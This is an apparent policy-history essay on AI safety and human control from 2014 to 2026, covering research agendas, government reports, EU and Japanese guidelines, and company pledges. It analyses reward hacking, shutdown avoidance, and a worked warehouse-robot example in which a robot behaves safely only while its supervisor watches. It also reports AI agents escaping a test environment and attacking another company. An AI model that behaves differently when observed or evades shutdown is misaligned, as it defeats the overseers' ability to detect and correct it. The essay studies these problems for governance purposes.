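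In its section on control, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses the instrumental subgoals of avoiding shutdown and gathering resources, and calls for work on corrigible systems. It also proposes studying goals of limited scope, and systems that give very little weight to the distant future and so might gain less from stockpiling resources. It suggests building simple systems that tend to avoid shutdown or gather resources, and experimenting on them. The paper presents these as topics for research and does not specify which problems a developer should solve before going ahead.

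### The comparison with home insurance

Russell and colleagues justify spending on such distant problems by comparing it to buying home insurance. A modest premium makes sense even though the house will probably never burn down, and research is likewise justified if the problems have a "non-negligible" probability of arising. They warn against confident denial by citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

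"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" compares funding safety research to buying home insurance, but the comparison leaves out two things. The probability the paper discusses is that somebody will build human-level AI, which corresponds to owning a house, while an insurance premium depends on the chance of a fire. Insurance also pays out after the fire, whereas safety research is worth funding only if it makes a disaster less likely. Smoke alarms would be a closer comparison, though nobody in 2015 knew whether the safety research would work.

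In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) includes both missing terms. His rough estimate multiplies the effectiveness of spending, the risk, and the value of life. He assumes that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk by 0.01 percent of its size, an effectiveness of 0.01. He puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent over two decades. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The product is 0.018, which implies that the country should spend about 1.8 percent of its national income on reducing the risk, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

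The best amount to spend depends heavily on the inputs. In a simplified version of Jones's fuller model, with his central assumptions about effectiveness, the best share of income is roughly 60 times the risk, minus 0.2. A risk of 0.5 percent gives 10 percent of income. A risk of 0.1 percent, which many people would still call non-negligible, gives a negative result, so the best amount is zero. Gilson (2026) reports that across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the model's best share averaged slightly more than 8 percent but was zero in about a third of them. Growiec and Prettner reach a higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), at least 10 percent of consumption a year for a risk of around 1 percent. But they compare a risky future with one in which the spending has eliminated the risk, and it is uncertain whether spending can do that.

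A non-negligible probability is therefore not enough by itself. Open Philanthropy made a similar point about its own grant, saying the most significant risk was that the research might contribute nothing useful. Still, Russell and colleagues asked only for a modest sum. Jones's minimum of 1 percent of US national income is now more than $310 billion a year, about 40,000 times what the 37 teams shared. Their research cost so little that it was worth funding just to find out whether larger sums would do any good.

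### Objections and replies

Much of the early criticism concerned the headlines. Newspapers and broadcasters presented the letter as a warning that machines might destroy humanity, although Bart Selman, who had helped with the text, told Popular Science that its purpose was partly to calm such talk. Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, partly blamed the letter's wording. He argued that if researchers declare that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", journalists will conclude that the researchers fear they are building something nobody can control.

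Littman also believed that an intelligence explosion contradicts what computer scientists know, because no fast program is likely to find exact solutions to most of the problems we associate with intelligence. People manage, he wrote, because "we cheat" by using simplified models of the world. But a machine could do the same, and do it better, so his argument counts more against unlimited intelligence than against machines that outperform people. Selman thought it "much less clear" that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians. But by the end of 2024, as Jones notes, OpenAI's o3 model was beating specialists in coding competitions and on doctoral-level science questions, and later systems have gone much further.

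Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, objected to the timing. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he compared work on evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars, a problem so remote that he would not know how to work on it productively. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, made an argument that also applies to Ng's objection. They said that the hardest questions may take decades to settle, so researchers should start before they need the results. The strength of this argument depends on whether researchers can do anything useful early. Part II was an attempt to show that they could, and experiments on simple systems were a more convincing example than containers for machines whose design nobody could yet describe.

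Russell and Tegmark were replying to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that had nominated "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" for its annual Luddite Award. ITIF (2016) announced the next month that these nominees had won with 27 percent of a public vote. ITIF feared that such talk would reduce funding for the field. Russell and Tegmark replied that investment had reached record levels during the debate, and argued that an accident could slow research more than any discussion of risk. They were right about investment, but its rise does not show that the worries were well founded.

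Some of the signatories were sceptics. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), published two months after the letter, Bengio complained that claims of extreme danger could confuse the public and might even lead "crazy people" to attack researchers. He has since come to take the danger seriously, and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Dietterich and Horvitz thought the risk of losing control was very small and far off, and wanted most of the effort to go into existing problems such as software bugs, cyberattacks and misunderstood instructions. They still wanted researchers to keep studying loss of control "via any pathway", including through systems that could do harm without being especially intelligent.

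## What governments proposed in Washington, Brussels and Tokyo

Like Dietterich and Horvitz, the White House put AI's existing problems first and left loss of control mainly to researchers. It set out this position in October 2016 in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies. Before publication, officials held five public workshops and collected 161 responses to a request for information.

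The European Parliament and the Japanese government were also preparing texts at the time. These called for human control of AI more directly than the White House did, but they were not binding on developers.

### Fairness and safety in the White House report

Four of the report's 23 recommendations deal with fairness and safety. Federal agencies that use AI for important decisions about individuals should take extra care to ensure, with evidence, that the systems are fair and effective. Agencies that help states and cities pay for such systems should review their grant terms to ensure that the products bought are transparent enough and that the sellers can show they work. Schools and universities should teach ethics and safety to AI students. AI and safety professionals should work together towards a mature field of AI safety engineering, comparable to safety engineering for aircraft and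 bridges. The recommendation on grants could have had the most force, because suppliers would have had to produce evidence to get the money.

The council treated unfairness and accidents as related technical problems, since both can happen when well-meaning developers do not fully understand what their system has learned. It borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a company trains a model to detect accounts with false names. The model learns that a unique first name is probably invented. People from a small ethnic group with its own first names may then lose their accounts, even though nobody intended this and the training data represented the population accurately.

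Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told one of the workshops that the most effective protection was to list many possible bad outcomes and write specialised tests for them. Such a list has the same gaps as the table of hazards in BS 8611. The council mentions a photo-captioning program that scored well in general tests but then labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned faces "gorilla".

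The report also states that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if its developers cannot be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. None of the recommendations made this a requirement. For products such as cars and drones, the council wanted regulators to start with existing rules and consider how much any new ones would slow innovation.

### "Little impact on current policy"

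The council discussed an intelligence explosion that might put AI systems beyond human understanding or control. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", mainly because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said that work on existing risks to security, privacy and safety would prepare officials for more extreme ones, and that the government should also fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

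The council also agreed with what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that AGI was at least decades away, and the covering letter called it "very unlikely" within 20 years. The council pointed out that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but that took 40 years. However, the report also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036, unless those researchers thought most of that probability fell between 2036 and 2040.

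Testing, monitoring and basic research are worth having whether or not the fears are justified, so the argument that the policies would be the same is sound for them. It does not work for expensive measures that make sense only if the fears are justified, such as limits on who may build the most capable systems. In 2016 nobody was close to building such systems, so the government could reasonably postpone those measures, but this was safe only if somebody noticed when the situation changed.

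The council made three further recommendations to provide that warning: a government subcommittee should track progress towards milestones and report to senior officials, the government should watch progress abroad, and companies should tell it when milestones were likely to be reached soon. Researchers had suggested milestones that might show AGI was approaching, such as a robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning, or a system that could learn to translate English into Spanish and then quickly pick up Chinese-to-French translation or Russian poetry. Ordinary chatbots can now do the latter. The council warned that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make progress harder to follow. The administration left office three months later, so the monitoring depended on its successor.

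A companion document of the same month went further into the control problem. This was NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, from the programme that coordinates federal research on computing. It cites both the research priorities of 2015 and the article by Dietterich and Horvitz, and lists "goal misspecification" among the main safety problems. In a paragraph on systems that rewrite their own software, it calls for research in four areas:

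- systems that monitor themselves for departures from their designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- systems that infer what their users value
- values that provably survive self-modification

The White House thus accepted much of the 2015 research agenda but declined to base policy on the fears behind it. The plan set no budget or deadline for any of the four areas.

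### The European Parliament's code and licence

In Brussels, the work began with the question of who is liable when a robot causes damage. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, led the work and presented a draft, *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), in May 2016. Committee members backed the proposals on 12 January 2017, and the news report *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017) took its headline from one short clause. The full Parliament adopted the final text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February by more than three votes to one.

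An annex contains a "Charter on Robotics", with a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. The engineers' code starts with four principles familiar from medical ethics: act in people's best interests, do no harm, respect their freedom to choose, and share the benefits fairly. Under the code, engineers should also take precautions in proportion to the risk, protect privacy, and promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public.

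The most technical item in the code is reversibility, which Parliament called "a necessary condition of controllability". A robot should have a model of which of its actions it can undo, and how. A household robot can put back a chair it has moved, for example, but it can't restore a letter it has shredded. This was a useful addition to an off switch, which prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones.

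The licence for designers is a list of instructions, each beginning "You should". Designers should make it possible to reconstruct a robot's decisions, make its behaviour as predictable as they can, and ensure that people can recognise it as a robot. They should get a favourable opinion from an ethics committee before testing it in a real environment. They should also "integrate obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", which should be "consistent with reasonable design objectives". Parliament did not define a reasonable objective or explain what should happen if one conflicted with the switch. A maker of driverless cars could fairly cite this wording to object to a switch that cuts the power in the fast lane, but a less careful firm could cite it to leave the switch out.

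Some of Parliament's wording closely matches the British rules of 2010, including that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents and that robots are products. But Parliament departed from those rules in arguing that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be regarded as simple tools. It asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Bryson had warned against shifting the blame in this way. Parliament added, however, that responsibility must lie with a human for the time being.

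The main text contains a much broader demand than the kill-switch clause. Parliament considered it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". This demand appears in a paragraph otherwise about robots complementing people and people's emotional attachment to robots, and Parliament gave no method for meeting it. Parliament also wanted it always to be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form humans can understand. Experts at the White House workshops had warned that explaining the behaviour of advanced systems was inherently difficult, so nobody knew how to meet this requirement.

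### What legal force it had

None of this was law. The code is voluntary by its own terms, and despite the name, no authority issues or can revoke the licence. Parliament cannot propose most European legislation itself, so it asked the Commission to propose a directive on civil law rules for robots. The Commission could refuse but had to give reasons, as EUbusiness explained before the final vote.

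The Commission did not propose the directive on robots. It later proposed rules for AI in general, with the AI Act in 2021 and a directive on AI liability in 2022, but abandoned the liability directive in 2025. Legislators passed the AI Act in 2024. It leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies but includes something like the kill switch, since the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. It is hard to say how much the 2017 resolution contributed to this requirement, because the Act passed seven years later and had many other influences.

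### Japan's principle of controllability

Japan proposed an international guideline for AI developers when it hosted a meeting of G7 information and communications ministers in April 2016. Its one-page handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, lists eight principles, including controllability as the third. The ministers agreed to continue the discussion. The Conference toward AI Network Society, an expert group under Japan's communications ministry, then expanded the handout into its *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*, published in July 2017.

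The draft added a ninth principle, on making systems work together, and weakened four of the original eight.

| Principle | Handout, 2016 | Draft guidelines, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Ensure that people can explain and verify the system's behaviour | Pay attention to whether people can verify its inputs and outputs and explain its judgments |
| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Pay attention to the controllability of the system |
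| Security | Ensure that the system is robust and dependable | Pay attention to the security of the system |
| Accountability | Achieve accountability to users and others | Make efforts to fulfil it |

Both texts are in English and the second is a "tentative translation", so some of the difference may come from the translators. But the change fits the group's stated aims. The group thought regulation inappropriate while the technology was still developing, did not want to burden developers excessively, and described the guidelines as "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law".

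In its comment on the controllability principle, the Conference says developers should assess risks before release, and it names two. One is reward hacking, as when a vacuum cleaner dumps its dirt to collect it again. The other is that a system may change as it learns in use and start doing things its developers did not intend. Developers could test for both in a laboratory or a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the system from affecting anything outside.

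Developers should then consider whether people could supervise the system through monitoring and warnings, and intervene by shutting it down, disconnecting it from networks or repairing it. The Conference's approach was better than the European Parliament's because it wanted developers to pay attention to whether these measures "are effective" instead of simply providing them, though only "to the extent possible" given the technology. It also allowed "other trustworthy AI systems" to do the supervising, although the handout had specified control by humans. That may be necessary for systems that act too fast for people to follow, but then somebody has to establish that the supervising system is trustworthy.

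The guidelines do not apply to development inside closed laboratories, partly to respect academic freedom and partly because such work affects society less. This exemption was reasonable for the AI of 2017, but it would also cover a company that built a far more capable system and kept it in its own laboratory, even though the Conference hoped its definition of AI would cover AGI. The group published principles for AI users in 2018 and guidelines for them in 2019.

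### Why an off switch is not enough

An emergency stop is a sound requirement for a lathe because the operator can see when something is wrong, and stopping the spindle makes the machine safe. The lathe also cuts the same way whether or not anyone is near the button, so what the operator sees is representative of how it behaves.

A system that learns when people are likely to stop it may lack this last property. The White House report quotes an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of the workshops. A cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might "simply hide when humans are around", so that they cannot tell it about new kinds of mess.

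An example with invented numbers can show how this affects an off switch. A robot cleans a warehouse during an eight-hour shift and is scored on the area it cleans. It covers 100 square metres an hour by the safe route, or 120 if it cuts across a walkway where it might knock somebody over. After three hours, a supervisor comes onto the floor and stays for two hours. If she sees the robot take the shortcut, she switches it off for the rest of the shift.

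| What the robot does | Area cleaned | Does she use the switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the safe route | 800 m² | No |
| Always takes the short cut | 360 m² | Yes, after three hours |
| Takes the short cut only when she is away | 920 m² | No |

The robot gets the highest score by behaving well for two hours and dangerously for six. It could learn to do this by trial and error, without knowing what a switch is. The switch works throughout, but the supervisor never has a reason to press it because the first and third robots look identical to her. The third robot behaves differently in front of her because of the switch.

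More capable systems would have more ways to avoid being shut down. Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to tamper with its off switch, and an IEEE committee was taking up the formal version of that problem while Parliament debated its resolution. Unplugging one computer may also fail to stop a program that runs on many, which is presumably why the Japanese group listed disconnection from networks separately.

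The three official texts would help the supervisor to different degrees. Parliament's clause would give her the switch. The monitoring recommended by the Japanese group, such as a camera that runs all day, might reveal the short cuts unless the robot learned to recognise when the camera was on. A sandbox test could also miss them if the robot could tell the sandbox from the warehouse. Of the four research areas in the American plan, inferring what users value comes closest to addressing the cause, since a robot that gave enough weight to people's safety would have no reason to use the walkway at all. That was still a research topic, whereas any manufacturer could fit a switch, so Parliament was right to ask for one. But it was wrong to suggest that people could "guarantee" control at all times with the means then available.

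### Human control in the statements of 2026

Ten years after the White House report, the British government made the distant concern its main one. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, set out Andy Burnham's view that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham warned that the world was approaching a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. His office, which had consulted the government's AI Security Institute, said frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". Burnham had also spoken to the heads of AI companies, including Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

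Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on four "guardrails" in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. People should be able to get AI to do what they want, tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The first guardrail is a more complete demand than a kill switch because it includes the ability to tell when a system is going wrong, which the supervisor in the warehouse lacked. The second and third begin to address who does the checking, which the Japanese and European texts mostly left to developers.

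Burnham is still asking for something engineers do not know how to provide. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. Until countries agree, the safeguards are only principles, and the British government is asking companies to be transparent rather than requiring it.

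The United States and China also adopted the language of human control that autumn, though mostly in connection with weapons. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping called for safeguards to keep AI "under human control", while Donald Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In 2016, the White House had used the idea of superintelligence only for a speculative future system.

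They met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In China's broader account, AI was to be "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the military agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

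It is unclear what "involved" requires, since the word describes both an officer who approves each target and one who approves a list of 500 in a minute because a computer recommended it. The White House had noticed this difficulty in 2016, when the council objected that "meaningful human control" of weapons, which other countries wanted, was undefined. The agreement also covers only who takes part in a decision, so an officer could approve every strike without being able to tell whether the system that proposed the targets was pursuing the goal its designers intended.

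## What companies promised in 2014 to 2016

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. They wanted it to improve public understanding of AI and work out best practices, according to the press release in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016).

### The Partnership on AI and its tenets

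The interim co-chairs were Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had already called for research on loss of control. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) hoped to break down barriers between the companies' AI teams. In Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, Horvitz promised a "fiercely independent" body, with people from policy, law and science on the board to balance the companies. But the companies funded the body and did not disclose how much they paid.

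The founders posted eight tenets on the Partnership's website, as McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016) reported. Most of the tenets concern how the companies should behave.

| Tenet | What the founders undertook, in short | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible | Conduct |
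| 2 | Educate the public and listen to it | Conduct |
| 3 | Support open research and discussion on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal effects | Conduct |
| 4 | Make AI research accountable to a broad range of people | Conduct |
| 5 | Involve the business community, to understand the concerns of particular fields | Conduct |
| 6 | Protect privacy and security, respect everyone affected, keep researchers socially responsible, make AI robust and reliable, and oppose uses that violate human rights or international conventions | Both |
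| 7 | Make the operation of AI systems understandable to people | Design |
| 8 | Create a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers | Conduct |

The sixth tenet comes closest to addressing safety. In it, the founders promised to ensure that AI "is robust, reliable, trustworthy, and operates within secure constraints". They did not define these terms. An engineer would need to know which conditions a system must be robust to and how often it may fail. "Secure constraints" could mean protection against hackers or limits that the system itself cannot bypass, and only the second has much to do with long-run control. The warehouse robot that takes the short cut when its supervisor is away could be called robust and reliable, since it cleans a large area every shift and has not been hacked.

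The seventh tenet might have helped the supervisor, but its stated purpose is to explain the technology to people, which is less demanding than finding out whether a system has the goals its designers intended. The eighth comes closest to addressing competition, though a company could be open and friendly with its rivals' scientists and still race against those rivals.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether members kept to the tenets. The Partnership on AI later explained that its directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide the results of individual projects, so the companies on the board cannot dictate the findings. This protects the research but gives the Partnership no power over a member that ignores it. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership had changed the attitude of its member companies.

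The Partnership has since grown and reported 126 partner organisations in 2024, according to the encyclopedia entry *Partnership on AI*. It still names the tenets as its guide in its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), but its recent work is more specific than the tenets. In 2025 it published on detecting the failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as they happen, and contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

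In 2026 it also examined what 13 developers, including all the founding companies or their parents, disclose about the effects of their models. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, quotes the main finding that outsiders know more than ever about how people use the models but do not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Outsiders therefore still can't tell whether the companies have kept the sixth tenet.

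The Partnership seems to have recognised the gap. In July 2026 it announced a "Progress Hub", where organisations will record what they are doing to make AI responsible, and an annual report that will assess the results. It said commitments need "evidence that they're being kept". The hub opens to the public in spring 2027, more than ten years after the tenets. Its value will depend on whether the annual report covers failures that companies choose not to record.

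### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders asked for safeguards when they sold their company to Google in January 2014. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told The Guardian in January 2017 that Google had promised a neutral board to oversee and advise on DeepMind's work. Tallinn believed that DeepMind had turned down a better financial offer partly for this reason, though he had not taken part in the negotiations. An interview, *The many challenges of AI safety*, describes two conditions of the sale: Google would not use the technology for military purposes, and the oversight committee would be separate from Google's corporate leadership.

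No outsider could check any of this. The public learned of the board through a leak, and three years later DeepMind still refused to say who sat on it or what it discussed. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in January 2016 that the board had convened and that its main purpose so far was to educate its own members. Bostrom defended the slow start, telling The Guardian that doing the job well mattered more than doing it quickly for a body concerned with long-term issues. That is a reasonable defence of the delay, but it does not explain why the names had to be secret. IEEE's committee on advanced AI was about to recommend review boards too, and such a board can hardly reassure outsiders who do not know who is on it.

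DeepMind was more open about a second board, set up for its work with British hospitals. It named the members, who included the editor of *The Lancet*, and the board planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Suleyman said members would be unpaid and could speak freely. But the board covered only health care and had no say over DeepMind's attempt to build AGI.

The founders later tried to get more independence from Google, including by moving to a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. If the interview is right about the terms of the sale, the founders had obtained nearly the opposite. They had little means of enforcing Google's promise because they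 worked for Google after the sale.

Google had also tried an outside council in 2019. According to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019), it was to have eight members and meet four times that year, but Google cancelled it after little more than a week amid protests over some of the members. DeepMind's internal review committee has lasted longer. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett) credits it with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

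The condition on military use did not hold either. In 2018 Google published seven AI principles and a pledge not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025. The 2026 commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* described the resignation of Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had tried to stop Google from agreeing to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The commentary called the outcome a cautionary tale because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that something like this would not happen.

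### OpenAI's founding statement and its Charter

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid this kind of dependence by having no owner. OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its co-chairs were Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and its backers committed $1 billion. It promised to encourage its researchers to publish, share any patents with the world and put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Outsiders could see whether it was publishing but had no power to judge whether it put humanity first.

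OpenAI's founders acknowledged that human-level AI could do enormous damage, but said almost nothing about how to prevent it. Only the word "safely" addressed the conflict between sharing AI and keeping it safe. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces their statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own website, the sentence now ends "as possible".

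OpenAI's Charter of 2018 was much more specific. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI expected safety concerns to lead it to publish less, and worried that the last stage of development might become a race that left no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

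This promise deals with competition more directly than any other company promise discussed here, but OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether the conditions held. Even if it gave a rival a 55 percent chance of building AGI within two years, it would also have to conclude that the rival was ahead and that its values and safety work were good enough. A company in a close race has reasons to doubt both. The promise could still have slowed a race if rivals had believed it and made the same one, since a developer that expected help would have less reason to skip its safety tests.

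In 2015, OpenAI's founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the $1 billion in the next few years. By 2019, OpenAI said it would need to invest billions, so it created a "capped-profit" company whose investors could earn a limited return. It restructured again in October 2025, under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that left the original non-profit in control of a new for-profit company. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured.

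The agreement gave outsiders some power to check OpenAI, which the founding statement had not. A year later, *OpenAI Report Card* judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but not their intent, because nine of the non-profit's 11 directors also sat on the for-profit company's board. The report came from critics who had opposed the arrangement, but the overlap does weaken the non-profit's control, since most of its directors also have duties to the company they are supposed to restrain.

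The five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) do not include the promise to stop competing. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the Charter's clause because it could apply even when OpenAI is in the lead, but Altman does not specify what would trigger it. OpenAI's instructions for its products are more detailed. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human oversight.

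On 30 November 2026, the day of Burnham's statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes proposals that the limits should be "evolving" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Downes considered this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that a limit means little if the developer can move it. The demand for safeguards is stronger, provided someone other than the developer decides whether they are sufficient.

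### Nadella's rules

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, set out six rules for AI in June 2016 in *The Partnership of the Future*, an essay for the online magazine Slate. AI should assist humanity, be transparent, increase efficiency without destroying people's dignity, protect privacy, be accountable so that people can undo unintended harm, and guard against bias. These rules are mostly about design, unlike the tenets of the Partnership on AI. The rule on undoing harm comes closest to addressing control of AI.

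Microsoft had needed that rule three months earlier, when Twitter users got its chatbot Tay to post racist messages and the company took it offline within a day. Microsoft could do this only because the harm was public and the chatbot could not prevent the shutdown. Nadella did not say how people would undo harm they had not noticed, or who would check that Microsoft followed the rules.

Microsoft later turned some of this into instructions. Its AETHER committee advises the company's leaders on AI, and in 2018 the company published ten guidelines for chatbots, which Robohub lists. One tells developers to have the chatbot hand the conversation over to a person when it goes beyond the chatbot's competence, and a tester can check whether this happens. In 2022 the company published its Responsible AI Standard, which sets requirements for its own product teams. Microsoft applies these requirements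 and reports the results itself, and its 2025 transparency report describes how it reviews products before release.

### Norms before law, or instead of it?

Critics charged that companies made such promises to keep governments from regulating them. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at MIT's Media Lab, argued this in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). Ochigame distinguished three options: no legal regulation, only voluntary principles; moderate regulation, which requires technical adjustments that do not much reduce profits; and restrictive regulation, which curbs or bans a technology. In Ochigame's view, companies promoted ethics to steer the debate away from restrictive laws, and the Partnership was part of that effort.

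The companies presented the Partnership as a way to work out good practice while the technology was still new. According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*, they said they would not use it for lobbying, at least for the moment. In the University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, one of the overseers of DeepMind's health work defended company ethics more fully. The overseer argued that law is a blunt instrument that large organisations can learn to game, and that it can only set a minimum. The overseer thought ethics should get companies to do more than the minimum, but could not replace regulation.

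The charge of placating legislators does not fit DeepMind's board well. The public learned of the board through a leak, so it could hardly have been meant for that purpose, and DeepMind, the smaller company, had demanded it. The Partnership is a likelier case because rival companies launched it together, in public, two weeks before the White House report, though this is still weak evidence of motive. Voluntary promises also did not prevent the AI Act in Europe, and the Partnership helped with the code of practice under it. This supports the companies' claim that shared norms can prepare the way for law, although a critic could reply that companies can also help write rules to keep them moderate.

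Nolan (2026) reports in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* that some of the same companies are now asking for rules, though their leaders disagree about who should make them. After its agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company, OpenAI urged California to add shutdown controls and independent audits to the state's AI safety law. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a plan modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for safety tests up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on the idea together, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI,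 Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Hassabis's plan also starts with voluntary cooperation, so Ochigame's objection would apply if the second stage never happened. But a model could fail one of these tests, whereas the Partnership's founders never said what would count as breaking a tenet.

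## IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design and the standards that came from it

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, had long experience of writing standards that products could be tested against. It is the world's largest technical professional association and in 2016 had more than 400,000 members in over 160 countries. Its standards association wrote the specification behind Wi-Fi, which a laptop must follow to join the network. In April 2016 IEEE launched an initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, according to *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a notice from Horizon, a research institute in Nottingham. The initiative was to produce a reference work for designers and propose subjects for formal standards.

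### The draft of December 2016

The first version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) came out on 13 December 2016, eight months after the launch. It has 136 pages, including chapters by eight committees, and more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments contributed. Winfield, who co-chaired the committee on general principles, described the work in an article of the same name, Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). The committees worked mostly by phone, to a very demanding timetable, and met in The Hague at the end of August. Their members included engineers, philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and diplomats. Winfield thought the non-engineers were essential because the work would need influential advocates. He estimated that 40 percent of the participants were women.

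The draft's low status made this speed possible. It carries a notice in capitals that it is not an IEEE standard, and the contributors added that it was not a code of conduct or a policy statement. Committee members did not have to agree with everything in their own chapter. They called their proposals "candidate recommendations" so that nobody would take them as final, and invited public comments until 6 March 2017. A formal standard has to pass a ballot, and the first one the initiative inspired took five years to finish.

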